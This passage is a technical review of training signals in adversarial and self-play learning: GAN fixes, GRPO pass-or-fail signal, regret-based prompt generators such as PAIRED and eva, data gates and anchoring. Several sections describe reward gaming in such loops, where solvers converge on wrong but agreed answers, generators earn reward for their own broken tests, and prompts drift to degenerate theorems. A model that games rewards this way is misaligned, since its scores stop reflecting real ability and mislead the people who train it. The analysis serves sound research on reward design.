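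Their own proposal is to add random noise to both real and generated samples before the discriminator receives them. The noise spreads both distributions over the whole space, so they overlap and no discriminator can be perfect. The amount of noise needed depends on how far apart the samples are. Suppose one real point and one generated point are a distance $d$ apart, and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma=d$, the optimal discriminator gives the generated point a probability of 0.38 of being real. If $\sigma=d/10$, the probability is about $2\times10^{-22}$, and the original loss again has practically no gradient. The noise must therefore be about as wide as the gap, but noise that wide hides finer detail, so it has to shrink as training proceeds. The GAN generator must also train on noisy versions of its samples. Otherwise the discriminator can ignore errors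 that lie exactly on the GAN generator's thin surface, and the GAN generator can exploit them to produce meaningless images at a low loss.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the measure of distance instead of the samples. The earth-mover distance, or Wasserstein distance, is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In the paper's example, real samples are spread along a vertical line at 0 and generated samples along a parallel line at $\theta$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ unless $\theta$ is 0, whereas the earth-mover distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the lines get closer.

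The method estimates this distance with a critic $f$, which gives each sample a score and not a probability:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The maximum is over functions whose slope never exceeds 1. In the example, the best critic is a ramp of slope 1 between the lines, and it pushes the generated line towards the real one with the same force at any distance. Further training makes the critic's estimate more accurate without flattening it, so it is safe to train the critic until it is nearly optimal. The published algorithm updates the critic five times for each update of the GAN generator.

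The method's weak part is how it limits the slope. After each critic update, the algorithm forces every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which Arjovsky and colleagues call "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. A wide range slows the critic's training, and a narrow one can make gradients vanish again in deep networks. They also argue that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse requires a GAN generator that optimizes against a fixed opponent. This holds only if the critic reaches its optimum again after every small change in the GAN generator, and five updates only approximate that.

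Another way to keep the discriminator ahead is to give it a higher learning rate. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) argues that the discriminator must learn a new pattern before it can pass it on to the GAN generator. A generator that changes too fast keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before it has learned anything from the old ones. The paper proves that training converges to a local equilibrium if both learning rates shrink over time and the ratio of the generator's rate to the discriminator's goes to zero. For example, the generator's rate could shrink as $n^{-0.9}$ and the discriminator's as $n^{-0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of updates. After 10,000 updates, the generator's rate would be about 6 per cent of the discriminator's. If both rates shrink at the same pace, theory guarantees only that the players keep returning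 to a region around the solution, and that region may be very large.

The proof requires smooth gradients, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation. It also requires that the discriminator settle at a local optimum if the GAN generator stops changing. The one-parameter Dirac-GAN violates this condition because its discriminator keeps getting steeper as long as the samples stay away from 0. Heusel and colleagues note that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can restore the condition. They also warn that the two learning rates do not directly show how much each network disturbs the other, so a GAN generator can sometimes have the higher rate without causing trouble.

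The two time-scale rule helps more with cycling than with vanishing gradients. It keeps the discriminator close to its optimum, where the classic GAN loss gives the generator no gradient. The rule therefore needs to be paired with a critic that still provides a useful gradient there, or with a penalty that stops the discriminator from becoming perfect.

### Silent prompts under pass-or-fail scoring

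A solver trained with GRPO on pass-or-fail marks can lose its signal too, because it learns nothing from a prompt unless some attempts pass and others fail. For a prompt with pass rate $p$ and a group of $n$ independent attempts, the probability of a mixed result is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 7.8% | 14.9% | 72.6% |
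| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34.4% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100% |

The formula gives the same value for pass rates of $p$ and $1-p$, so prompts that are too easy provide as little training signal as prompts that are too hard. A GAN lacks this symmetry because its training aims for a complete win by the generator, whereas a solver that passes every prompt has only run out of useful ones.

A GAN generator that faces a strong discriminator gets a tiny gradient at every step, whereas a solver trained with GRPO gets no signal from most hard prompts and a large one from the rest. With eight attempts per prompt at a pass rate of 0.02, about six prompts in seven contribute nothing. The seventh contributes a lot because GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, which gives a single correct answer among eight an advantage of about +2.65. Larger groups can therefore recover a signal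 from hard prompts if the solver succeeds at least occasionally, but they require more computation.

Finer scoring also helps. In the coding experiments in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the solver's reward is the share of five unit tests that its program passes. A program that passes two tests therefore gets a higher reward than one that passes only one, although both are wrong. This partial credit helps the solver in roughly the same way that the earth-mover distance helps a GAN generator, because it rewards getting closer before anything fully succeeds.

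The prompt generator can also lose its training signal, for instance when all the prompts that GRPO compares are impossible. The effect is similar when the solver's attempts become nearly identical, because they then all pass or all fail, even on moderately difficult prompts.

### Rewards based on failure and regret

If a prompt generator is rewarded more when the solver fails, its best strategy is to write impossible prompts. Researchers who trained agents in simulated worlds had already run into this problem and found two ways around it.

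Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of an agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by carrying it out, for example by walking through a maze and switching on a light. Bob then has to repeat what Alice did or undo it. If they take $t_A$ and $t_B$ steps, their rewards are

$$R_A=\gamma\max(0,\,t_B-t_A),\qquad R_B=-\gamma\,t_B$$

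where $\gamma$ only sets the scale. When Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the steps that remained in the episode. In an episode of 80 steps, Alice therefore earns $60\gamma$ for a 10-step task that defeats Bob but only $20\gamma$ for a 30-step one. Alice does best with the simplest task that Bob can't yet do.

A task that Bob repeats from Alice's starting point is certainly possible, because Alice has just done it. This guarantee limits the method to worlds that the experimenter can reset, or in which Bob can reverse every action. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that in small deterministic worlds, Alice earns nothing at equilibrium and Bob knows the shortest route between any two states. They compare Alice to a GAN generator that finds difficult examples for a discriminator, but add that Bob has to complete the challenge rather than classify it.

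Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, removed the need for a demonstration. Their method, PAIRED, has an adversary that builds an environment and two agents that both attempt it. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist is the adversary's ally. The adversary and the antagonist maximize an estimate of regret, and the protagonist minimizes it:

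$$\text{regret}=U(\text{antagonist})-U(\text{protagonist})$$

Here $U$ is the total reward an agent collects. In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the adversary earns nothing for building it. If faster solutions earn more, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes, so the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the protagonist fails.

A plain adversary rewarded for the agent's failure built mazes whose goals the agent could not reach, while PAIRED's mazes grew longer and stayed solvable. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes designed by a person, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, agents trained against the plain adversary in 10 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes in none. On the hardest maze, only PAIRED agents succeeded, in 18 per cent of trials. In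 a second experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the plain adversary's strength matched the robot's, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

In theory, PAIRED's protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret at equilibrium, provided that the adversary and antagonist make the best joint response. Training those two separately does not ensure that they do. Without that condition, the protagonist is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which means little if the antagonist is weak. If the protagonist and antagonist both fail a task, its estimated regret is zero even if a better agent could solve it.

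### Three prompt-generator rewards under pass-or-fail marks

Dennis and colleagues reduce noise by estimating regret as the antagonist's best run minus the protagonist's average run. A language-model loop can copy this with one solver by subtracting its average score from its best score. With pass-or-fail marks, the best attempt scores 1 if any attempt passes, so the estimate is 1 minus the pass rate, or zero if every attempt fails. This is the common reward that *CompassPlay* describes, so a single-solver regret estimate just rewards failure while excluding impossible prompts.

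Subtracting the worst attempt's score from the best attempt's is even simpler, since the result is 1 when a group contains both passes and failures and 0 otherwise. *Self-Questioning Language Models* rewards its prompt generator in much the same way, while R-Zero's reward is highest when the pass rate is one half.

| Passes out of 8 | Solver failure | R-Zero | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
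|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty that earns the highest best-minus-average reward depends on the number of attempts. For a prompt with true pass rate $p$ and $n$ attempts, the expected reward is $1-p-(1-p)^n$, which is largest at a pass rate of 26 per cent with 8 attempts and 6 per cent with 64. Increasing the number of attempts therefore pushes the prompt generator towards harder prompts, even if the reward formula stays the same. The expected value of best minus worst is the probability that the solver's group contains both passes and failures, so it rewards a prompt only for how likely it is to be usable by GRPO. The pass rate that maximises it is the same for any number of attempts.

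All of these estimates can reward a prompt whose outcome is random, even though the solver can't learn from it. Suppose a prompt asks the solver to guess the result of a coin toss. The pass rate stays at one half, so the prompt gets the maximum score from R-Zero's reward and from best minus worst, and 0.5 from best minus average. Its true regret is zero, because no solver could do better. Only a reward based on the best achievable average would reject the prompt, and a training loop can't observe that average.

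*Self-Questioning Language Models* has a more practical version of this weakness. For coding problems, the prompt generator also writes the five unit tests, and it earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. If one test is wrong, a correct program passes the other four, and the prompt generator earns full reward for its own mistake. For arithmetic, the printed formula also fails to exclude prompts that are too hard, because it gives a reward whenever at least one answer matches the most common answer, which is always true. The description of the experiments gives a more sensible rule that requires at least two matching answers.

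The method still worked on a model with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 79 to 95 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on linear equations. On 123 programming problems, a coding model of the same size improved from 32 to 39 per cent. Some of the improvement in multiplication and equations came from learning the answer format, since a reward for format alone raised those scores to 83 and 55 per cent.

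### How eva chooses and rewrites prompts

Ye and colleagues brought regret to open-ended prompts scored by a reward model. Their method is called eva, and they published it in 2024 and revised it in 2025. They define regret as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the prompt generator, $\pi_\theta$ the solver and $\pi^*$ the best possible solver. The prompt generator maximizes this quantity, and the solver minimizes it.

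The expression has the opposite sign from the usual one. It subtracts the best possible reward from the solver's reward, so it can't be positive. If the players optimized it as written, the prompt generator would produce prompts that the solver already answers perfectly, and the solver would answer as badly as possible. The algorithm still does what Ye and colleagues intended because it uses only the size of the difference.

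Nobody knows the best possible solver, so eva estimates the regret from the solver's own responses. By default, eva measures a prompt's informativeness as the highest reward-model score among six responses minus the lowest. The version that creates new prompts during each training step uses the highest minus the average. If the solver finds no good answer in six attempts, the estimate is low even when the true regret is high. Errors in the reward model can also widen the gap and make the estimate too high.

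One round with DPO has five steps.

1. The solver writes six responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The procedure draws a quarter of the prompts, with probability proportional to informativeness.
3. A language model rewrites each selected prompt several times. Its instructions ask it to add constraints, ask for more depth, replace general ideas with specific ones, require more reasoning steps, or move to a new topic.
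4. The new training set takes 80 per cent of its prompts from the rewritten ones and 20 per cent from the originals.
5. The solver writes six responses to each new prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

Eva does not train its prompt generator with gradients. The generator consists of a sampling rule and a fixed set of rewriting instructions, and only its starting prompts change. Ye and colleagues avoid gradient ascent on regret because it could make training unstable, and they leave a trainable prompt generator to future work. The rewriting model doesn't receive the scores, and the default procedure does not check whether a rewritten prompt still has a wide gap. Eva's success is therefore evidence that choosing and rewriting prompts well helps, but not that a trained adversary would remain stable.

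The main test used Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult requests, and a GPT-4 model judges each answer against one from an older GPT-4. One round of ordinary DPO on 10,000 prompts raised Gemma's win rate from 41.3 to 51.6 per cent. The table shows the effect of a second round, with either prompts from eva or 10,000 fresh prompts from the same mostly human-written collection. SPPO, SimPO and ORPO are alternatives to DPO.

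| Training method | After one round | Second round with eva | Second round with fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

With DPO, eva did about as well as fresh prompts, which makes it useful when none are available. The gain was much smaller on AlpacaEval 2, another test of instruction following, where the length-adjusted win rate rose from 55.0 to 55.4. Accuracy on school mathematics did not improve. The gain on Arena-Hard also depended on how much data the solver had already trained on. After DPO on 60,000 prompts, the solver scored 58.9, and a round of eva added only 0.7 points.

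A reinforcement learning version that creates prompts throughout training did better on both benchmarks. It scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard using its 10,000 original prompts and 20,000 more, compared with 62.7 for ordinary training on 60,000 prompts. Part of the improvement may come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the solver, which the published set-up lists among the models available for rewriting.

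### What the ablations explain

To find out which part of eva matters, Ye and colleagues changed only the selection rule in the DPO round.

| Prompts that the procedure favours | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None, uniform choice | 57.5 |
| High variance of scores | 54.8 |
| High average score | 58.5 |
| Low average score | 56.7 |
| Narrow gap between best and worst | 52.3 |
| Wide gap between best and average | 60.0 |
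| Wide gap between best and second best | 60.0 |
| Wide gap between best and worst | 60.1 |

Rewriting uniformly chosen prompts, which requires no measure of regret, accounts for 5.9 points of the 8.5-point gain. Selecting prompts by the gap adds the other 2.6. Selection without rewriting scored 55.3, so neither part alone produces the full gain. The choice of rewriting instructions mattered about as much as the choice of prompts, with scores ranging from 57.2 to 60.6. The best score came from instructions that asked only for more complexity.

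The result for variance is hard to explain. Variance and the gap between best and worst both measure how widely the six scores spread. If the gap is $R$, the variance must lie between $R^2/12$, when four scores sit midway between the best and worst, and $R^2/4$, when three scores sit at each end. Ye and colleagues argue that prompts with the same variance may have very different gaps, but these limits mean the larger gap can be at most about 1.7 times the smaller. They also report that the two measures are only weakly correlated across prompts, which is possible only if most prompts have similar gaps or the two measures came from different sets of responses.

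Chance is a more plausible cause than concentration on fewer prompts. If each of the 500 requests counts as one independent win or loss, a win rate near 55 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so scores of 54.8 and 57.5 could come from equally good solvers. The difference between 54.8 and 60.1 is harder to dismiss. Variance does concentrate the selection, because it grows with the square of the gap and so gives a prompt with twice the gap about four times the weight. But Ye and colleagues also tried a greedy version that takes only the prompts with the widest gaps, and it scored 59.5 even though it concentrates the selection more.

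The minimax-regret theory doesn't explain the ranking either. The gap between best and average is closest to the definition of regret, yet it did no better than the gap between best and worst. The gap between best and second best, which ignores the solver's typical answer, scored the same. The ablations support favouring prompts with a clearly best response, but they don't show that the benefit comes from regret.

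### Do hard prompts help?

Many prompt generators are rewarded for prompts whose responses score low on average, so it matters whether such prompts are good training material. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tested this without a prompt generator. They took about 61,000 existing prompts from UltraFeedback, the collection that eva also starts from, and ranked them by the average reward-model score of ten responses, counting those with low averages as hard. They then used DPO to train the solver on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

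The hardest quarter of the prompts was the least useful. The table compares it with random samples of the same size from the other prompts, using length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Solver | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

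The first two solvers did slightly better when trained without the hardest quarter of the prompts than when trained on all of them. The strongest of the three learned almost as much from hard prompts as from easier ones, so the harm from hard prompts seems to depend on the solver's ability.

Xiao and colleagues then tried to make the hard prompts useful to the Tulu model, which scored 34.4 after training on the full set. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard gave 33.8, and choosing the preferred response from 20 samples instead of five gave at most 33.6. Taking preferred responses from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 34.4 in one setting and only 26.1 in another. They conclude that the limit is the solver's capacity, not the quality of the responses. That conclusion is too firm, because the solver may almost never write responses like those of a much stronger model, and training on such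 responses causes difficulties in DPO.

Keeping only the easiest 30 per cent of prompts raised the Tulu model's score to 38.9. Some of that gain may come from tuning, since 30 per cent was the best of several shares tested on the same benchmark. The improvement on Arena-Hard was smaller, from 38.8 to 40.1.

The ablation in eva is consistent with these results, even though eva's rewriting makes prompts more complex. Favouring prompts with low average scores did worse than choosing uniformly, and favouring those with high averages did better. The method selects prompts for a wide gap between the scores of the solver's answers, which can occur whether the average is high or low. Judging by AlpacaEval scores before training, eva's solver was also stronger than the two that hard prompts held back. A solver may therefore benefit from more demanding prompts as long as some of its answers are clearly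 better than others.

A reward for low average scores ignores that condition. It also compares scores across prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss leaves such comparisons arbitrary. This flaw was probably minor for Xiao and colleagues, since GPT-4o agreed with their sorting of a sample of prompts into four difficulty levels more than 85 per cent of the time.

Prompts that are too hard also have different effects under the two training methods. With GRPO and pass-or-fail marks, a prompt that the solver always fails leaves the solver unchanged. DPO with a reward model trains the solver to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, even when all six answers are bad. This may be why adding the hardest prompts made two of the solvers slightly worse instead of only wasting time.

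## Filters, quality judges and outside data

A reward for difficulty favours any prompt the solver sometimes gets wrong, however strange. A GAN generator has less freedom because the discriminator also sees real samples, which keeps the generator's output closer to the data. A loop that starts without real prompts needs a substitute for this constraint. It can filter faulty prompts out of the training data, reward the prompt generator according to a judge's ratings of prompt quality, or draw on real examples and documents.

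### Seven runs with and without a data gate

*Survive or Collapse* tested whether the gate or the reward keeps a loop stable. A single 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python functions and then predicted what they would print, much as in Absolute Zero. With the gate on, a task entered the training pool only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every readable response entered.

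The runs also differed in where the correct answers came from. A grounded solver was rewarded for matching the Python interpreter's output. An ungrounded solver's reward for each answer was the share of its 16 attempts that gave that answer, so if 12 agreed, each of those 12 earned 0.75 even if the answer was wrong. The prompt generator earned 1 minus the solver's pass rate. That pass rate was the share of answers that matched the interpreter's output if the generator was grounded, or the output the generator had claimed if it was not.

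The researchers repeated the runs in an artificial language with 15 operators that was not in the model's earlier training data. Every valid program in the language returns exactly one integer, so no output could be ambiguous.

| Prompt generator | Solver | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
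| Grounded | Ungrounded | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the outcome depended on the gate. A gated loop whose rewards didn't use correct answers reached 0.67, while every ungated loop ended far below the untrained model. Without the gate, solvers trained this way came to agree on wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, their reward for agreement was close to 1 and their accuracy close to 0. All GRPO advantages are zero at that point, so further training doesn't correct the solver.

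The grounded solvers failed because the ungated prompt generator wrote programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering or the display of decimals. These programs have no single correct answer, so a reward based on their output isn't really grounded. In the artificial language, where this can't happen, grounded solvers without a gate stayed at or near the baseline. The paper's claim that no reward suffices without a gate therefore holds for its Python task but not in general. The gate's advantage in the artificial language is also uncertain, because the best ungated run scored only 2 points below the weakest gated one, and with 150 test problems each score has a standard error of about 4 points.

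A gate doesn't remove the bad solution either, because a solver that answered "0" to every valid program would still get full marks for agreement. The gated solvers did not learn to do this in runs of up to 700 steps, perhaps because correct attempts agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. The paper reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear how reliably gated solvers avoid the bad solution.

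Among ungated Python loops with an ungrounded solver, the one with a grounded prompt generator collapsed faster, which looks paradoxical. The paper attributes this to the grounded prompt generator writing cleaner programs, which make the solver's attempts more likely to agree. That conflicts with the paper's description elsewhere of ambiguous programs as the easiest to agree on. In the artificial language, the loop with the grounded prompt generator ended higher (0.38 versus 0.18), so the evidence for the effect comes from a single pair of runs.

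### How much leakage the loop tolerates

*Survive or Collapse* then let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the failing programs through the gate, with both roles ungrounded. Accuracy on the Python task was 0.674 with no leakage, 0.668 at a leak rate of 5 per cent and 0.651 at 20 per cent, but it fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent. In the training data, the gap between the solver's reward for agreement and its true accuracy had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44 at a leak rate of 5 per cent.

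The solver's average score over several kinds of coding task did not reveal the collapse. At a leak rate of 40 per cent, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, although the solver had lost nearly all ability at the task it was practising.

These thresholds won't transfer directly to other loops, because the leak rate is not the share of bad tasks in the pool. If a share $f$ of all proposals fails the check, the share of bad tasks among those admitted is

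$$\frac{\varepsilon f}{1-f+\varepsilon f}$$

If a gate accepts every good proposal and 20 per cent of bad ones, 17 per cent of the proposals it accepts are bad when half of all proposals are bad, and 64 per cent are bad when nine in ten are. The share of bad prompts among those a leaky gate accepts therefore rises if the prompt generator gets worse during training.

The paper compares its threshold with a theorem about fixed task sets, which predicts that learning fails only when a checker passes wrong answers more often than right ones. The loop collapsed even though its checker was much better than that, and the paper attributes the collapse to feedback between the two roles. The comparison is loose, though, because the theorem concerns errors in marking answers, while the leak rate concerns which tasks enter training.

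In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 5 per cent. By step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. The paper concludes that loosening the gate does harm even after training has settled. Yet the run that leaked at 5 per cent from the start held at 0.668, so the low score may be partly due to variation between runs.

A strict gate can leave the solver with too few new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals qualified for the pool, or about one new task per step. In the fully grounded run, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly until step 440 by replaying old tasks, and then stopped improving. Admitting broken programs did not help, because proposals were rejected mainly for being the wrong difficulty. The paper suggests occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

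### A judge of prompt quality

In formal theorem proving, the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs, so wrong labels can't cause a collapse, but prompt generators still drift. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a prover with 7 billion parameters on 3,323 theorems for about 200 rounds. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts three roles from the same model.

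1. The prompt generator receives each unsolved theorem and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every original and new theorem, and trains on its correct proofs.
3. A frozen judge, the Guide, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.

The prompt generator's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the Guide's score. The difficulty score is 1 minus the pass rate, or zero for theorems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. The Guide rates relevance $r$ from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion $c$ from 0 to 4, and redundant premises $p$ as 0 or 1. Its score is

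$$\max\big(0,\; r+(2-c)+(1-p)\big)$$

unless $c$ is 3 or 4, in which case the score is zero. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises scores 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the product is 4.5 before rescaling. The same theorem with a tangled conclusion would earn nothing. The solver still trains on theorems that the Guide rates poorly, so the Guide is part of the reward and not a data gate.

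Without the Guide, the prompt generator began to write theorems whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Such theorems made up less than 10 per cent of the originals but more than 80 per cent of the generated ones, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times its original length. A proof needs to establish only one alternative, but the solver must work out which one. This could explain how these theorems taught little mathematics but still had the intermediate pass rates that earn reward.

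With the Guide, the share of such theorems stayed near its original level. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because Bailey and colleagues wrote the rubric after inspecting flawed theorems, and it explicitly gives such conclusions a zero. The number of original theorems solved is a better test.

| Version | Original theorems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no new theorems | Baseline |
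| New theorems unrelated to the unsolved ones, no Guide | No better than baseline |
| Frozen prompt generator, no Guide | Above baseline |
| Trained prompt generator, no Guide | Higher still, fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Full method | Highest, fitted ceiling 67.1% |

Basing the new theorems on unsolved ones mattered most. Without this, the prompt generator still wrote many theorems of useful difficulty, but practicing on them did not help with the unsolved ones.

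The Guide's contribution is less certain. The ceilings come from curves fitted to the training record, and when Bailey and colleagues refitted one curve on random halves of its data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent. If both ceilings vary that much independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is as large as the gap between them. The full method solved more theorems at every stage, though, so the Guide probably helps a little.

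Even the drifting prompt generator beat the frozen one, because the solver soon mastered the theorems the frozen model could write and fewer useful ones were left. Adapting to the solver therefore helped more than avoiding strange theorems. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) also leaves the prompt generator untrained, but uses each updated solver to set the target for the next round of tasks, which might keep providing useful tasks.

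The method raised the fitted ceiling by 7 per cent over ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, the small prover had solved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. The full method also solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved, although it had made about twice as many attempts by then.

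### How the solver can starve the prompt generator

A quality judge is useless if the solver's pass rates carry no information. Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly and its eight attempts at a theorem became almost identical, so nearly every theorem had a pass rate of 0 or 1. Both rates give a difficulty score of zero. The prompt generator's reward multiplies that score by the Guide's rating, so it was also zero for these theorems, however highly the Guide rated them. The prompt generator stopped learning, and the loop solved no more theorems than CISPO did alone.

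The runs in the table used a simpler objective for the solver. The solver trained only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. This avoids making it ever more certain about theorems it already proves reliably. The solver's entropy stayed stable and its pass rates remained spread out, so the prompt generator still had a training signal. Bailey and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus or a KL penalty could make grouped methods usable as well.

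In a GAN, the generator loses its training signal when the discriminator is too accurate. When language models write challenges for each other, the challenge writer can lose its signal in the same way if the solver always fails in the same way.

### Documents and human examples

The unsolved theorems gave that loop an outside target. Documents can provide such a target when there is no list of problems to solve. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the prompt generator passages from 20,000 mathematical and general documents. The generator writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. One model fills both roles, but as the generator it has knowledge from the document that it lacks as the solver.

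Early in training, a passage about the scale of the solar system led to a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, the same passage led to a question about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star. Answering that question requires a calculation with ratios.

Liu and colleagues' method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 tests from 35.8 to 44.9. In the same comparison, R-Zero reached 39.5 and Absolute Zero, which trains only on code, reached 40.7. Using questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model gave 43.0. Removing the documents from Liu and colleagues' method lowered its score from 43.9 to 40.7.

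The choice of reward also mattered. The prompt generator's reward is $\exp(-(v-0.25)^2/0.02)$, where $v = p(1-p)$ and $p$ is the pass rate. It equals 1 at a pass rate of one half, 0.82 at a quarter and 0.37 at an eighth. The table compares this reward with others, all used with the same documents.

| Prompt generator's reward | Seven mathematics tests | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus pass rate, as in Absolute Zero | 48.2 | 30.8 |
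| Fixed reward for a mixed result | 48.6 | 31.6 |
| R-Zero | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| SPICE | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The paper gives overall averages of 40.7 for the first reward and 44.9 for the last. But the two parts of the first figure average 41.9 when weighted by the number of tests. Using 41.9, the choice of reward made a difference of about 3 points, roughly as much as the documents did.

A question drawn from a document can still be flawed, because the loop accepts any question in the right format and doesn't separately check that the extracted answer is correct.

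R-Few, a method by Yu and colleagues, keeps R-Zero's reward but anchors the prompt generator with a few human-written questions. The solver also trains on human questions of medium difficulty, which are given extra weight. The table shows averages over nine tests.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
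| R-Few, about 11,600 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, 5 per cent of the human data was as useful as all of it. R-Few also adds a warm-up stage, human questions for the solver and a new difficulty filter, so the examples shown to the prompt generator are not the only source of its gain over R-Zero. Removing either the warm-up or the filter lowered the mathematics score by 1.9 points, and freezing the prompt generator lowered it by 3.0. The paper describes a reward for resembling the human questions, but neither its printed formula nor its algorithm includes one.

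The examples did seem to restrain the style of the prompts. R-Zero's questions became extremely long after about 50 steps, which made them harder without requiring deeper reasoning, while the length of R-Few's questions stayed steady under nearly the same reward. Human examples from one field also tended to improve the solver most in that field, so someone running such a loop could choose examples to steer what the solver learns.

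### Valid bugs that nobody would write

In one code-repair study, a strict data gate did not keep the training bugs realistic. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model to put bugs into correct programs and to repair them. The gate admitted a bug only if the program still ran and failed at least one test. The model's repairs improved at first but later got worse, most of all on bugs written by people. The training bugs were valid and suitably difficult, but they had become unlike the mistakes that occur in practice.

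Anchored self-play uses 900 reference bugs to prevent this. The prompt generator earns a bonus when its edit resembles the nearest reference edits more than its recent output did. The solver also practises on the reference bugs. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired in 127 test programs, for bugs from four sources.

| Training | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | Human | Human-edited model code | Average |
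|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 25.8 |
| Frozen bug writer, with reference bugs | 10.2 | 12.6 | 58.3 | 30.7 | 27.9 |
| Self-play | 8.7 | 12.6 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 21.3 | 21.3 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 36.1 |

Most of the gain from anchoring is on bugs written by language models. On bugs written by humans, anchoring added fewer than two repairs in 127. Plain self-play did better than no training on every source, probably because Choi and colleagues used validation data to select a checkpoint, which avoided the worst of the decline. Plain self-play averaged only 20.9 in a separate comparison in the same paper, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

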